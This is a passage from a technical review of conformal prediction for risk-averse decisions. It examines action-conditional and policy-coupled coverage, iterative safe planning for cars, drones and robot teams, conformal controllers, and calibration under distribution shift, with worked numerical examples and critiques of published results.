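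The theorem states that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then for every action a,

P(true label in the final set, given that its max-min action is a) ≥ 1 − α.

If the cases are also independent and no scores tie, this coverage is at most

1 − α + (number of actions) / ((n + 1) × P(a)).

Both limits have the same form as those Gibbs and colleagues proved for groups fixed in advance. The lower limit would give the guarantee that RAC lacks, and it would hold for any classifier and any distribution.

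### What the proof establishes

The appendix proves a slightly different guarantee, which conditions on the action that follows from the λ's fitted with the *true* label. The system can't identify that action without the true label. It takes the max-min action for the final set, which combines the results of several fits, one for each candidate label, and this action can differ from the one in the proof.

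Suppose a patient's X-ray is on the borderline between No Action and tests. In the fit that assumes the patient is healthy, λ for No Action is just under the value at which this patient would need tests, so the set is {Normal}. In the fit that assumes COVID-19, the patient would count as a miss for No Action. This pushes λ slightly higher, and the patient's set grows to all four labels, so COVID-19 is kept. The final set therefore contains both Normal and COVID-19, and the system orders tests. If the patient is healthy, the proof counts a success for No Action even though the system ordered tests. Without such successes, the miss rate among patients who actually get No Action could exceed 5%.

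With thousands of calibration cases, one extra case hardly changes the λ's, so few patients should be close enough to the borderline for this to matter. The theorem may well be nearly true as stated. But the proof doesn't limit the size of the discrepancy, and it could be large enough to matter for an action the system takes only a few dozen times.

The proof also needs the optimiser to find a point where the pinball loss is exactly stationary, meaning that coverage balances within every action. This requirement is mild for Gibbs and colleagues, because their groups are fixed and their loss is convex, so standard solvers reliably find its minimum. In AC-RAC, changing the λ's switches cases from one action to another, which can make the loss jump. Zhu and colleagues point out that this switching makes the ideal version of the problem non-convex, yet their proof that the algorithm converges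 relies on an inequality that holds in general only for convex functions. In the experiments, they ran the algorithm for a fixed number of rounds, 300 for the X-rays and 200 for the films.

If the algorithm stops early while coverage for some action is still too low, the guarantee overstates that action's coverage by the shortfall. A hospital could check for this by measuring each action's miss rate on patients whose data were not used in calibration. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of Quarantine decisions miss, it would need at least 59 such decisions with no misses. If the system quarantines 2.7% of patients, collecting 59 Quarantine decisions would take about 2,200 test patients.

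### Results on chest X-rays

Zhu and colleagues used the same data, classifier and utilities as Kiyani and colleagues, and repeated the experiment with 40 random seeds. At α = 0.05, the systems took these actions:

| Action | RAC | AC-RAC | Ordinary conformal sets | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 30.94% | 4.87% | 4.72% | 44.45% |
| Antibiotics | 0.68% | 1.11% | 0.14% | 1.82% |
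| Quarantine | 0% | 2.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Additional Testing | 68.38% | 91.31% | 95.13% | 53.73% |

(The ordinary sets use one minus the model's probability as the score.)

Zhu and colleagues report that only AC-RAC had valid coverage for every action, while the other set-based methods had too much coverage for some actions and too little for others. Critical errors, in which a vulnerable patient gets a high-risk action, affected 0.35% of all patients under AC-RAC, compared with 3.99% under RAC.

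A separate table gives the coverage for one unnamed action as 87.1% with RAC and 92.7% with AC-RAC. The action is almost certainly No Action, because multiplying each method's miss rate by its share of No Action decisions reproduces its critical error rate: 12.9% of 30.94% is 3.99% for RAC, and 7.3% of 4.87% is 0.36% for AC-RAC.

The critical error rate fell by a factor of about 11, mostly because AC-RAC chose No Action less often. It sent home fewer than a sixth as many patients, while the miss rate among those it sent home fell by a factor of less than two.

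The miss rate of 7.3% is also above the 5% target. It is about 15 of the 206 patients sent home, in a test set of 4,234. If the true rate were 5%, a result at least this high would occur about one time in ten. The result therefore doesn't show that the guarantee fails, but it fits poorly with the claim that coverage is valid for every action.

Zhu and colleagues also made this action rarer in the calibration data, reducing its share from 5.3% to 1%, 0.5% and finally 0.1%. AC-RAC's coverage for the action stayed between 93.1% and 93.4%. At 0.1%, only about two calibration cases are left, while a separate 95% threshold would need 19. The stable coverage suggests that those cases had little influence on the decisions, so the test is only weak evidence that the method can calibrate rare actions.

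Further experiments used longer lists of six, eight and ten actions, with made-up utilities. AC-RAC's critical error rate was 0.21% for each list, compared with 3.35% to 4.70% for RAC.

### How much the sets still tell the system

AC-RAC's sets contained 3.373 of the four labels on average, 3.7% more than RAC's 3.252. Zhu and colleagues cite this small increase as evidence that the stronger guarantee doesn't come from excessive caution.

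Set size is a poor guide here, as it was for RAC, and the actions show the drawback much more clearly. AC-RAC ordered tests for 91% of patients, compared with 68% under RAC, so its classifier led to something other than tests for only one patient in 11. AC-RAC chose No Action about as rarely as ordinary conformal sets did.

RAC's published figures are also inconsistent. Every action except Additional Testing requires a set with one label, so 31.62% of RAC's sets must have had just one. Even if all the others had contained four labels, the average size would be 3.05, well below the reported 3.252. The reported sizes and actions may come from different runs or different versions of the sets. If the reported actions are right, AC-RAC's sets were at least 10% larger than RAC's.

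The extra tests may be worthwhile, because under RAC about one in eight of the patients sent home was ill, which few hospitals would accept. A hospital might also find the classifier too weak to justify sending many patients home at a 5% miss rate. Further calibration can only redistribute the existing classifier's errors, whereas a better classifier would let AC-RAC choose No Action more often without raising the miss rate.

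RAC never chose Quarantine. Zhu and colleagues present this as a sign that methods with marginal guarantees rely on a few dominant actions, but never choosing an action is not a safety failure in itself. For a patient with COVID-19, testing has a utility of 8 and quarantine 10, so RAC lost little utility by testing these patients.

### Results on films

The second experiment used Kiyani and colleagues' film-recommendation task, in which the only two actions are to recommend a film or not. AC-RAC's miss rate was at or below the target for both actions, while each of the other set-based methods exceeded it for at least one. AC-RAC also made substantially fewer critical errors than the other methods. Its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

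The task also shows that coverage can be a stricter requirement than safety. Not recommending a film has utility 0 whatever the rating, so a certificate of 0 can never fail for that action, even if the prediction set misses the true rating. Zhu and colleagues had to add a small term, 0.1 × (3 − rating), to break ties between the utilities. For actions like this, part of the calibration effort goes into covering outcomes that make almost no difference to the decision.

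### When an action is very rare

With four actions and 2,000 calibration cases, close to the number in the X-ray experiment, the upper limit on coverage for Quarantine is

95% + 4 / (2,001 × 0.0272) = 95% + 7.3% = 102.3%.

Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the limit is uninformative. It drops below 100% only with more than about 2,940 calibration cases, and keeping the extra term to one percentage point requires about 14,700 cases. For Additional Testing, which 91% of patients get, the extra term is only 0.2 percentage points.

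The upper limit is meant to rule out needless caution, so Quarantine doesn't become unsafe when the limit fails. But we then can't use the theorem to tell whether a rare action is well calibrated or the system takes it only when nearly certain.

The lower limit has a different weakness for rare actions. It holds on average over calibration sets, so a single calibration can fall well short of it when few patients receive an action. Of 2,000 calibration patients, about 54 would get Quarantine and 22 Antibiotics. If those 22 were a group fixed in advance, a single calibration would have about a 10% chance of leaving that group with a miss rate above 10%, twice the target. AC-RAC chooses its groups during calibration, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly, but there is no reason to expect AC-RAC to be more reliable with so few cases.

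### Limits that remain

AC-RAC works only with a finite list of actions. A system that chooses a steering angle or a drug dose would have to divide the range into steps, and the theorem would then apply to the choice among those steps. Finer steps leave fewer calibration cases for each action. With 50 equally common steering angles, 2,000 calibration cases provide 40 per angle. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the threshold vary smoothly with the action, but this would need a new proof.

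The guarantee for each action is still an average over the patients who receive it. When the clinic sent home 300 patients with very clear X-rays and 100 with fairly clear ones, the miss rate for No Action was exactly 5% overall but 11% for those with fairly clear X-rays. Patients in that group are given the same stated reliability as everyone else who goes home.

The guarantee limits only how often certificates fail, not how large the loss is when they do. In the X-ray task, sending home a patient with COVID-19 has a loss of 10. If that loss were 1,000, action-conditional safety at α = 0.05 would still allow it for up to one in 20 patients who get No Action. Zhu and colleagues name conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst cases, as a possible next step.

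Coverage for an action also applies only to the cases in which the system takes it. If a hospital starts sending home patients whom AC-RAC would have tested, it cannot use the past miss rate for No Action to predict what will happen to them. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) points out that when a system makes decisions in sequence, good coverage in the rounds where it took an action does not guarantee good coverage of that action's outcome over all rounds. AC-RAC avoids part of this problem by assuming that the outcome, such as the disease a patient already has, is the same whatever the system does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* drops that assumption and uses a separate prediction set for each action.

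## Actions that change the outcome

The methods described so far treat the outcome as fixed, like a disease the patient already has. But in many decisions, the action affects the outcome. How fast a patient recovers depends on the treatment, and where a pedestrian walks depends on how the car approaches. When prediction sets help choose the action, they also influence the outcome they are supposed to contain.

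Statisticians describe such choices with *potential outcomes*, where Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the system took action a. The same patient might recover in 6 days after surgery but in 15 days on drugs. Doctors see only one of these potential outcomes, because the patient gets only one treatment. A diagnosis is the special case in which Y(a) is the same for every action.

Past records are a poor guide to the outcomes of actions unless we know how people chose those actions. If surgeons operated mostly on strong patients, the recorded recovery times mostly reflect strong patients. If a system then recommends surgery to everyone, recoveries will take longer on average than in its calibration data.

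### Why covering each action separately is not enough

One approach is to build a separate prediction set C(x, a) for each action a. The max-min rule then chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility over its own set. Even if each set has 95% coverage for its own potential outcome, coverage for the chosen action can fall below 95% because the rule selects among the sets.

Suppose a hospital has ten drugs for a condition. For 95% of patients, a given drug's set is "recovery in 7 to 14 days", which is correct. For the other 5%, a separate group of patients for each drug, the set is "2 to 4 days" but recovery would take 20. Half of all patients therefore have one drug with a falsely optimistic set. The max-min rule picks that drug for them, so the system's chosen sets are wrong 50% of the time.

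The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so here it can't exceed 10 × 5% = 50%. Choosing the smallest of several sets for one outcome had the same effect.

Raising coverage to 99.5% for every drug would bring the bound down to 5%. This takes at least 199 calibration patients per drug and makes all the sets larger, including those for drugs the system would rarely choose.

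### Covering the outcome that actually occurs

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, by Yurui Zheng and Ying Jin, proposes a requirement that concerns only the chosen action. Let a*(x) be the action that the max-min rule selects from the sets for a case with features x. Policy-coupled coverage means that

P(Y(a*(X)) is in C(X, a*(X))) ≥ 1 − α.

In the drug example, this probability is 50%, although every drug's prediction set has 95% coverage. When the condition holds, the worst utility over the chosen action's set is a valid utility certificate, for the same reason as with a diagnosis.

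Zheng and Jin prove that if the decision maker knows only that policy-coupled coverage holds, no policy has a better worst case than max-min. Policy-coupled coverage doesn't limit the outcomes of actions the policy rejects, so those outcomes could be as bad as possible.

A stricter requirement is coverage of the outcome under *every* policy. This does not lower the best achievable average certificate. Given any sets with policy-coupled coverage, we can add every possible outcome to the sets of the rejected actions. This can only lower the worst-case value of those actions, so the choice and its certificate stay the same. The outcome is then certain to be covered when a policy picks a rejected action, and is covered as before when it picks the max-min action, so every policy has coverage of at least 1 − α.

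The best sets also reach the same average certificate as the best policy designed directly, without sets. Kiyani and colleagues' equivalence therefore still holds when actions change outcomes, whereas it held in only one direction for guarantees about each action.

### Learning from other people's decisions

To build such sets, Zheng and Jin developed Policy-Coupled Risk-Averse Conformal Prediction (PC-RACP). It uses records of past cases, each with features, the action someone took and the outcome that followed. It first settles which action each case will get and only then calibrates the sets, so that calibration can't change the action:

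1. Divide the records into three parts. On the first, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the features and the action.
2. On the second, find the reward per unit of coverage, β, at which the model's estimated average coverage reaches 1 − α. This works as in Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) and fixes an action for every possible case.
3. From the third part, keep only the cases in which the past action matches the one the new policy would take. Give each a weight of 1 divided by the probability that someone like this patient got that action in the past.
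4. Choose the smallest β at which the covered cases have at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new case, which counts as a miss.
5. Compute the highest certificate that any action reaches at this β according to the model. The new case's set contains the outcomes for which the fixed action is at least that good.

Step 5 keeps the fixed action ranked first. Its set uses the best certificate available, so no other action can score higher in the max-min comparison.

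The weights correct for doctors' past preferences. Suppose the calibration data come from 100 younger and 100 older patients, and doctors operated on 80% of the younger ones and 20% of the older ones. If the new policy would operate on everyone, the matching cases are the 80 younger and 20 older patients who had surgery. Weights of 1.25 and 5 make the two groups count equally, as they will under the new policy, since 80 × 1.25 and 20 × 5 both equal 100. If the sets miss for 2 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, the unweighted miss rate is 6%, but the expected rate under the new policy is (2 × 1.25 + 4 × 5)/200, or 11.25%.

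Counting the new case as a miss plays the role of the "+1" in split conformal prediction. At α = 0.05, the calibration weights must add up to at least 19 times the new case's own weight, or the method must use its most cautious setting. On average, the weights add up to the number of cases in the third part of the data. If doctors gave a treatment to only 1% of patients like the new one, that patient's weight is 100, and the method needs about 1,900 calibration cases to avoid that setting.

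The theorem requires independent cases and known probabilities for the past actions. Those probabilities can depend only on recorded features, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving the action the policy would choose. A randomised trial meets these conditions by design, but ordinary hospital records may not. If surgeons judged patients' strength by looking at them and didn't write it down, the patients they operated on are stronger than their records suggest, and no weight computed from the records can correct for this. Ordinary conformal prediction of a diagnosis needs no such assumption about past actions, because the diagnosis doesn't depend on why someone chose a treatment.

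### Simulated decisions and marketing emails

Zheng and Jin first tested PC-RACP on simulated data with three actions, four outcomes and 30,000 cases, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They compared it with RAC, which doesn't account for how actions affect outcomes, and with a version that uses the outcome model without calibration. PC-RACP's coverage was close to the target at every α from 0.02 to 0.20, and it had the highest average certificates. RAC's coverage fell slightly short because it learned from outcomes under the old actions and then took different actions. The uncalibrated version also missed the target and had the lowest certificates.

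Zheng and Jin made the test more realistic by estimating the probabilities of past actions instead of using the true ones. But the simulation had no hidden reasons for past actions, which are the main worry with real records.

The second test used a randomised email campaign with 64,000 customers, two-thirds of whom got an advertisement. The outcome was whether the customer visited the shop's website, and the utilities were:

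| Action | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

PC-RACP again stayed close to the coverage target. RAC's coverage was higher than necessary this time, so ignoring the effect of the action can make coverage either too low or too high. PC-RACP's average certificate was higher at every α. At low α, this was because it more often narrowed the set for customers who weren't emailed to {no visit}, which raises the certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At high α, it emailed more customers than RAC did, nearly always with the set {visit} and a certificate of 0.90.

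Zheng and Jin call this higher utility, but they compare average certificates, which can rise while the true average utility falls. In an invented example, 10% of a shop's customers visit without an email and 20% visit after one, and the shop cannot tell customers apart. Without emails, the set {no visit} has 90% coverage and a certificate of 0.40. At α = 0.2, only 80% coverage is required, so the shop emails one customer in seven and gives them the set {visit}. Average coverage is then exactly 80%, and the average certificate rises to 0.47. But the certificate fails for 80% of the customers who get an email, and the true average utility drops from 0.385 to 0.367.

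The rise in emails at high α fits this pattern, though the published results don't settle whether the misses were concentrated on one action. Action-conditional coverage would rule that out, because it limits the miss rate for each action. Policy-coupled coverage, like RAC's guarantee, is still an average over all cases.

### A tube around a predicted path

A robot or car makes many decisions in a row, and a single error can cause a collision. If a car plans 50 steps ahead and builds a separate set for the pedestrian's position at each step, the chances of a miss can add up. To guarantee 95% coverage over the whole path by the union bound, each step would need 99.9% coverage, which requires at least 999 recorded paths.

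Robotics researchers avoid this by giving each path a single score, its largest error at any step:

score = max over t of the distance between the predicted and the actual position at step t.

The ordinary ranking argument applies to this score, so if the threshold is r, the pedestrian stays within r of the predicted position at *every* step with probability at least 1 − α. The prediction set is a tube of radius r around the predicted path, and 19 recorded paths are enough for a finite radius at 95%. But the tube is as wide at the first step as at the last, even though a pedestrian's position is much easier to predict a tenth of a second ahead than five seconds ahead.

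The planner then keeps the car at least the required safety distance plus r from each predicted position. With a safety distance of 0.8 m and an r of 1.2 m, the car stays at least 2 m from each predicted position. If the pedestrian's path is inside the tube, the car never comes closer than 0.8 m to the pedestrian.

### When the plan changes the pedestrian

Suppose engineers recorded those paths while the car drove slowly, and the planner uses the resulting radius to choose a faster route. Pedestrians react by stopping or jumping back, so their paths no longer come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the 95% guarantee no longer applies. Recording new paths with the faster car gives a new radius, but the planner then produces a new plan, and the pedestrians' behaviour changes again.

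Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the plan gradually and putting a limit on how much each change can matter. Their method works in episodes:

1. Start with a radius large enough that the first plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Carry out the current plan n times, record the paths, and compute the radius q that the current plan needs.
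3. Bound how far a new plan could move the pedestrian. This is a constant β_T times the largest change in any of the car's control inputs.
4. Choose a new radius that is at least q plus this bound, make a plan with it, and start again.

Step 4 is itself circular, since the change of plan depends on the new radius. One solution is to search for a radius that works. A quicker one assumes that the plan changes smoothly with the radius. Let κ be the most that the pedestrian's path can move, in metres, for each metre by which the radius changes. The condition becomes

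r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|,

and if q is below the old radius, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ·r_old) / (1 + κ).

For example, if the old radius is 2 m, the recorded paths need only 1 m, and κ is 0.25, the new radius is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 m. The extra 0.2 m covers the pedestrian's reaction to the 0.8 m reduction in radius. If nobody reacted (κ = 0), the car could use 1 m straight away.

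If the assumptions hold and a plan exists for the new radius, each episode is safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the recorded paths. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set α to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 in their experiments. The confidence applies to each episode separately. After 20 updates, the 5% chances of a bad calibration can add up to 100%, so the method does not guarantee that every radius used was valid.

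### What the bound requires

The constant β_T comes from Lipschitz constants, which here limit how much the pedestrian's next position can change when the car's position or controls change slightly. These effects compound, so if a small difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10% at each step, the factor that multiplies the bound is about 16 over 10 steps and about 1,160 over 50. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical bound can be far too conservative even for moderate horizons. They suggest estimating the constants from data, which lowers the confidence in the result.

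People's reactions may not have a Lipschitz constant. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb can decide to cross because the car is very slightly slower, and their path then changes by several metres. A bound that assumes smooth reactions therefore fails in the situation where it matters most.

The method also needs a safe first plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this requirement natural because a large enough radius is usually valid for any plan. On a busy street, however, a radius that large may leave the car without a safe path.

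Collecting the data can also be dangerous. A plan that is safe with probability 90%, carried out 1,000 times, can lead to about 100 unsafe runs in a single episode. That is acceptable in a simulator, where the experiments were run, but not on a real street. Data from a simulator only help if the simulated pedestrians react as real ones do.

### A car, a pedestrian and five drones

In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the prediction model left out this reaction by design. The car planned 50 steps ahead, had to stay at least 0.8 units from the pedestrian, and carried out each plan 1,000 times. With the full method, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled at about 0.78. Coverage stayed at or above the 90% target, and the plans became more efficient.

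Recalibrating in each episode without the extra margin failed. The first recordings came from a very cautious plan that hardly disturbed the pedestrian, so the next radius was far too small for the bolder plan it allowed. Coverage, the share of paths inside the tube, dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the plan stopped changing much. Two methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero. A path outside the tube doesn't necessarily mean a collision, especially when the pedestrian is moving out of the way, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

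In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one episode and to about 1 m after five. More than 90% of paths stayed inside the tubes, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal than with any of the three simpler methods. But there were no collisions with any of the methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and so changed their behaviour very little. The experiment therefore shows that the method can be efficient, but not that it prevents accidents.

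The experiment also departs from the theory in two ways. The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3, but the experiment used 0.6, and the radius still settled. The second departure affects safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a radius for each of the five quadcopters and used the largest, intending safety to hold for all of them at once. This ensures 90% coverage for each quadcopter, but the chance that all five stay inside their tubes could be as low as 50%. Calibrating on the largest error across all five in each run would fix this, just as calibrating on the largest error across time steps does for a single trajectory.

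### Teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar approach for robots that work together. Each mission, meaning one complete run of a task, yields one score for each type of robot. If all the robots must stay within their error margins, the score is the largest error in the team. If one robot in five may exceed its margin, the score is the second-largest of the five errors. Robots in a team influence one another, so their errors aren't independent, but this doesn't matter as long as the missions are independent. The sample size is then the number of missions, not the number of robots.

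The robots compute the scores and margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. As in the work on pedestrians, each new margin has to cover the errors measured under the old margins plus a bound on how much the change in margin could increase them. If no margin satisfies this, the team returns to its initial margin, which must again be assumed safe.

In one simulation, teams of three ground vehicles and three drones kept formation while steering around obstacles. The margins covered errors in the robots' predicted accelerations, with a 90% coverage target and 300 missions per update. The full method kept coverage above the target throughout. When Cherenson and Panagou left out the allowance for the changed margins, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided after the first update. Calibrating only once was much worse. Calibrating each robot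 separately also fell short for the drones after the fifth update, because it did not account for changes in the other robots' margins.

The allowance slows the updates because, in this simulation, the bounds let errors grow by about ten times the change in the margins. For a single type of robot with a factor of 10, each update could close only one-eleventh of the gap between the current margin and the measured errors. If the measured errors were larger than the current margin, no new margin could satisfy the condition, and the robots would have to return to the initial margin.

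In another simulation, six drones carried a load together. The method reduced the largest vertical error from an average of 10.5 cm without margins to 7.7 cm, but raised the typical error from 5.3 to 5.6 cm.

Allowing some robots to fail also weakens the guarantee for any one of them. In a third simulation, on tracking a moving target, up to one robot in five could exceed its margin, and this limit had to hold in at least 90% of missions. A robot picked at random is therefore guaranteed only a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of staying within its margin.

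### Adjusting after every decision

Online methods don't require bounds on how people react. They use the outcome of each decision to adjust the next prediction set. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, a system lowers its working value of α after each miss, making the next set larger, and raises it slightly after each success. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target.

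The conformal decision theory of Lekeufack and colleagues applies the same idea to the decisions themselves and needs no prediction sets. The system has a setting λ that makes it bolder as it increases, such as the speed of a conveyor belt. After each decision it observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η controls how fast the setting changes. Adding up the first t updates and rearranging gives

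average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

This is plain arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of events, even if people react to every move the system makes. The average loss approaches the target as long as λ can't keep falling forever. To ensure this, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the system is "eventually safe": there is a cautious setting λ_safe such that K steps in a row at or below it keep the average loss over those steps within the target, whatever happens. The average loss is then at most

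ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If λ starts 1 above the safe setting, η is 0.1 and K is 5, the extra term is 15/t, which falls to 5 percentage points after 300 decisions and 1 point after 1,500. The assumption is plausible for a conveyor belt, which can always slow down, but harder to defend for a car in traffic, where stopping can also cause a crash.

In a simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt and failed more often at higher speeds. The controller kept the average rate of failed grasps within 5% over 2,000 steps and did as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates in advance.

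### Failures at the worst moments

A factory can tolerate failed grasps as long as there aren't too many overall. An acceptable average isn't enough for collisions, because it doesn't reflect when they happen, and this kind of controller tends to act most aggressively just before conditions become dangerous.

Suppose ε is 0.05, η is 0.1, and a delivery robot has just reached its safe setting. It then crosses an empty square for 190 steps without a failure, so λ rises by 0.005 at each step, or 0.95 in total. When the robot reaches a crowd, λ is far too high to be safe. Each failure lowers λ by 0.095, so it takes ten failures in a row to get back to the safe setting. Over the 200 steps, the average loss is exactly 5%, and the cycle can repeat at every crowd.

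A larger η doesn't help here, because it speeds up the rise in λ as much as the fall. Capping λ does help, because λ then has less far to fall, but choosing a good cap requires knowing in advance which values make the robot too bold. Adaptive conformal inference has the same weakness. Its sets shrink during quiet periods and can be too small when something unexpected happens.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on drone footage of a busy campus crossing, with a simulated robot that had to get to the other side. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m to the nearest person. These are some of the results:

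| Planner | Time to cross | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| Adaptive conformal sets, η = 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Very cautious | never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | no |

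With η at 100 or more, the controller got the robot across safely and faster than the planner with adaptive sets. That planner sometimes enlarged its sets so much that the robot had to stop, and people then walked into it. The people were in recorded footage and couldn't react to the simulated robot, so the experiment doesn't test the reactions that the theory allows for. It also covers only one scene, with one start and one goal.

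Every planner in the table met the 2 m target, including the three that hit someone. Even the robot that ignored people kept an average distance of 4.1 m, because most of the time nobody was near it.

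## Deployment data that differ from calibration data

Deployment data can differ from calibration data even if a system's own actions don't affect the outcomes. A hospital may buy a new scanner, a car calibrated in summer may drive in snow, or a language model calibrated on its own may start working alongside other models. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift. The new cases are then not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

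### How a fixed threshold loses coverage

The nine calibration patients in the first example had scores of 0.03, 0.06, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.85. For a target of 80%, the threshold was 0.62, which covers eight of the nine. Suppose another hospital uses the same threshold, but its scanner produces blurrier images, so the model's probability for the true disease is 20 percentage points lower. Similar patients there would have scores 0.2 higher (up to the maximum of 1). The sixth score would be 0.54 and the seventh 0.67, so the threshold would cover only six of the nine.

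*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that a shift can change coverage by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is 3%, coverage of 90% can drop to 87% at worst.

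A large drop in coverage may barely change the size of the prediction sets, so an engineer who monitors only set size could miss it. Correia and Louizos tested an image classifier on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. With a 90% target, coverage was 79% under the mildest corruption and 30% under the most severe. The average set grew only from 2.7 to 3.3 labels, out of 1,000 possible labels.

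### When only the mix of cases changes

The method of Gibbs and colleagues protects against a set of covariate shifts, in which only the mix of features changes. If the exact change is known, the system can use a simpler method, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, that gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population.

The method needs the density ratio v(x), which is how common features x are in the new population divided by how common they are in the calibration population. For a new case with features x, calibration case i gets the weight

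wᵢ = v(xᵢ) / (v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ) + v(x)).

The threshold is the smallest t for which the calibration cases with scores up to t have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If the total weight of all calibration cases is less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite. When v is 1 everywhere, each weight is 1/(n+1) and the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

Suppose 20% of patients at the old hospital are over 70, compared with 60% at the new one. The density ratio is then 3 for the over-70s and 0.5 for everyone else. Suppose also that only two of the nine calibration patients, with scores of 0.62 and 0.85, are over 70. For a new patient under 70, the scores up to 0.62 carry 65% of the weight and the scores up to 0.85 carry 95%, so the threshold rises to 0.85. For a new patient over 70, all nine calibration patients together carry only 76% of the weight. Two older patients are too few to rule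 out any disease, so the set contains them all.

Reweighting can't fix the scanner problem. If the calibration data contain no blurry images, the density ratio for a blurry image is infinite, and no weighting of those data can show how the model scores blurry images.

Hospitals also rarely know the density ratio and have to estimate it from the features of old and new patients, which is hard for images. Errors in the estimate can reduce coverage by up to half their average absolute size over the calibration population. If 60% of the new patients in the example were over 70 but the hospital believed only 40% were, it could lose up to 20 percentage points of coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the loss is smaller when the errors in the ratio are only weakly related to the scores. But the hospital can't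 determine the size of the loss from the calibration data and the estimated ratio.

### What one weighted calibration can promise

The guarantee for reweighted sets is still an average over calibration sets. A single calibration is less reliable than before, because a few cases with large weights can determine the threshold. Pournaderi proves that if the density ratio is known and never exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data,

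miss rate ≤ α + B√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This is Vovk's bound for a single calibration with an extra term B times as large. It is very pessimistic when the ratio is high for only a few patients. Pournaderi's main result largely replaces B by R, the average density ratio over the share α of the *new* population where the ratio is highest. For large n, the extra term is then at most about

√(2Rα(1 − α) ln(1/δ) / n).

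In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1.05% of the new one, so the ratio is about 21 for the subgroup and 0.99 for everyone else. At α = 0.05, B is therefore 21, but R is only 5.2 because most of the 5% of the new population with the highest ratios is outside the subgroup. With 10,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the simple bound guarantees only 69% coverage. A refinement that still depends on B guarantees 91.6%, and the bound based on R guarantees 93.8%.

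To be 95% confident of reaching the full 95% coverage, the system would run the method at an α of about 0.038. With only 500 calibration cases, the required correction exceeds 0.05, so the certified set contains every outcome. Pournaderi also proves that any rule with a single threshold for all cases incurs a penalty under a shift. The unavoidable part of this penalty grows with the average density ratio in the new population, which is 1.2 in this example.

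### Enlarging the threshold by a known bound

Robust conformal prediction doesn't need to know how the data changed, only by how much at most. Suppose a share ρ of the new scores can be anything at all, and the rest differ from the old ones by at most ε. Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues showed in 2025 that coverage stays at or above 1 − α if the threshold is

(calibration score at level 1 − α + ρ + (2 + ρ − α)/n) + ε.

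The higher level compensates for the scores that can take any value, and adding ε compensates for the limited shift in the others. With 1,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, the system uses the 932nd-smallest score instead of the 901st and then adds ε. If ρ is at least α, the level exceeds 1 and the set contains everything. For the hospital with the blurry scanner, adding 0.2 to the old threshold gives 0.82, which covers eight of the nine patients again.

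Finding ρ and ε is difficult because the old data can't supply them, and a bound large enough for any plausible change may make the sets useless. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the bound small by first predicting how the errors change. Their planner measures a feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors for those conditions, and the planner calibrates on these. The bound only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

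The test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a car had to avoid two other moving agents. The calibration setting had one pattern of movement. Ten other settings changed the agents' speeds and moved their destinations sideways step by step. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The generative model was trained on only five of the ten settings. The target was 90% coverage over all time steps and both agents together.

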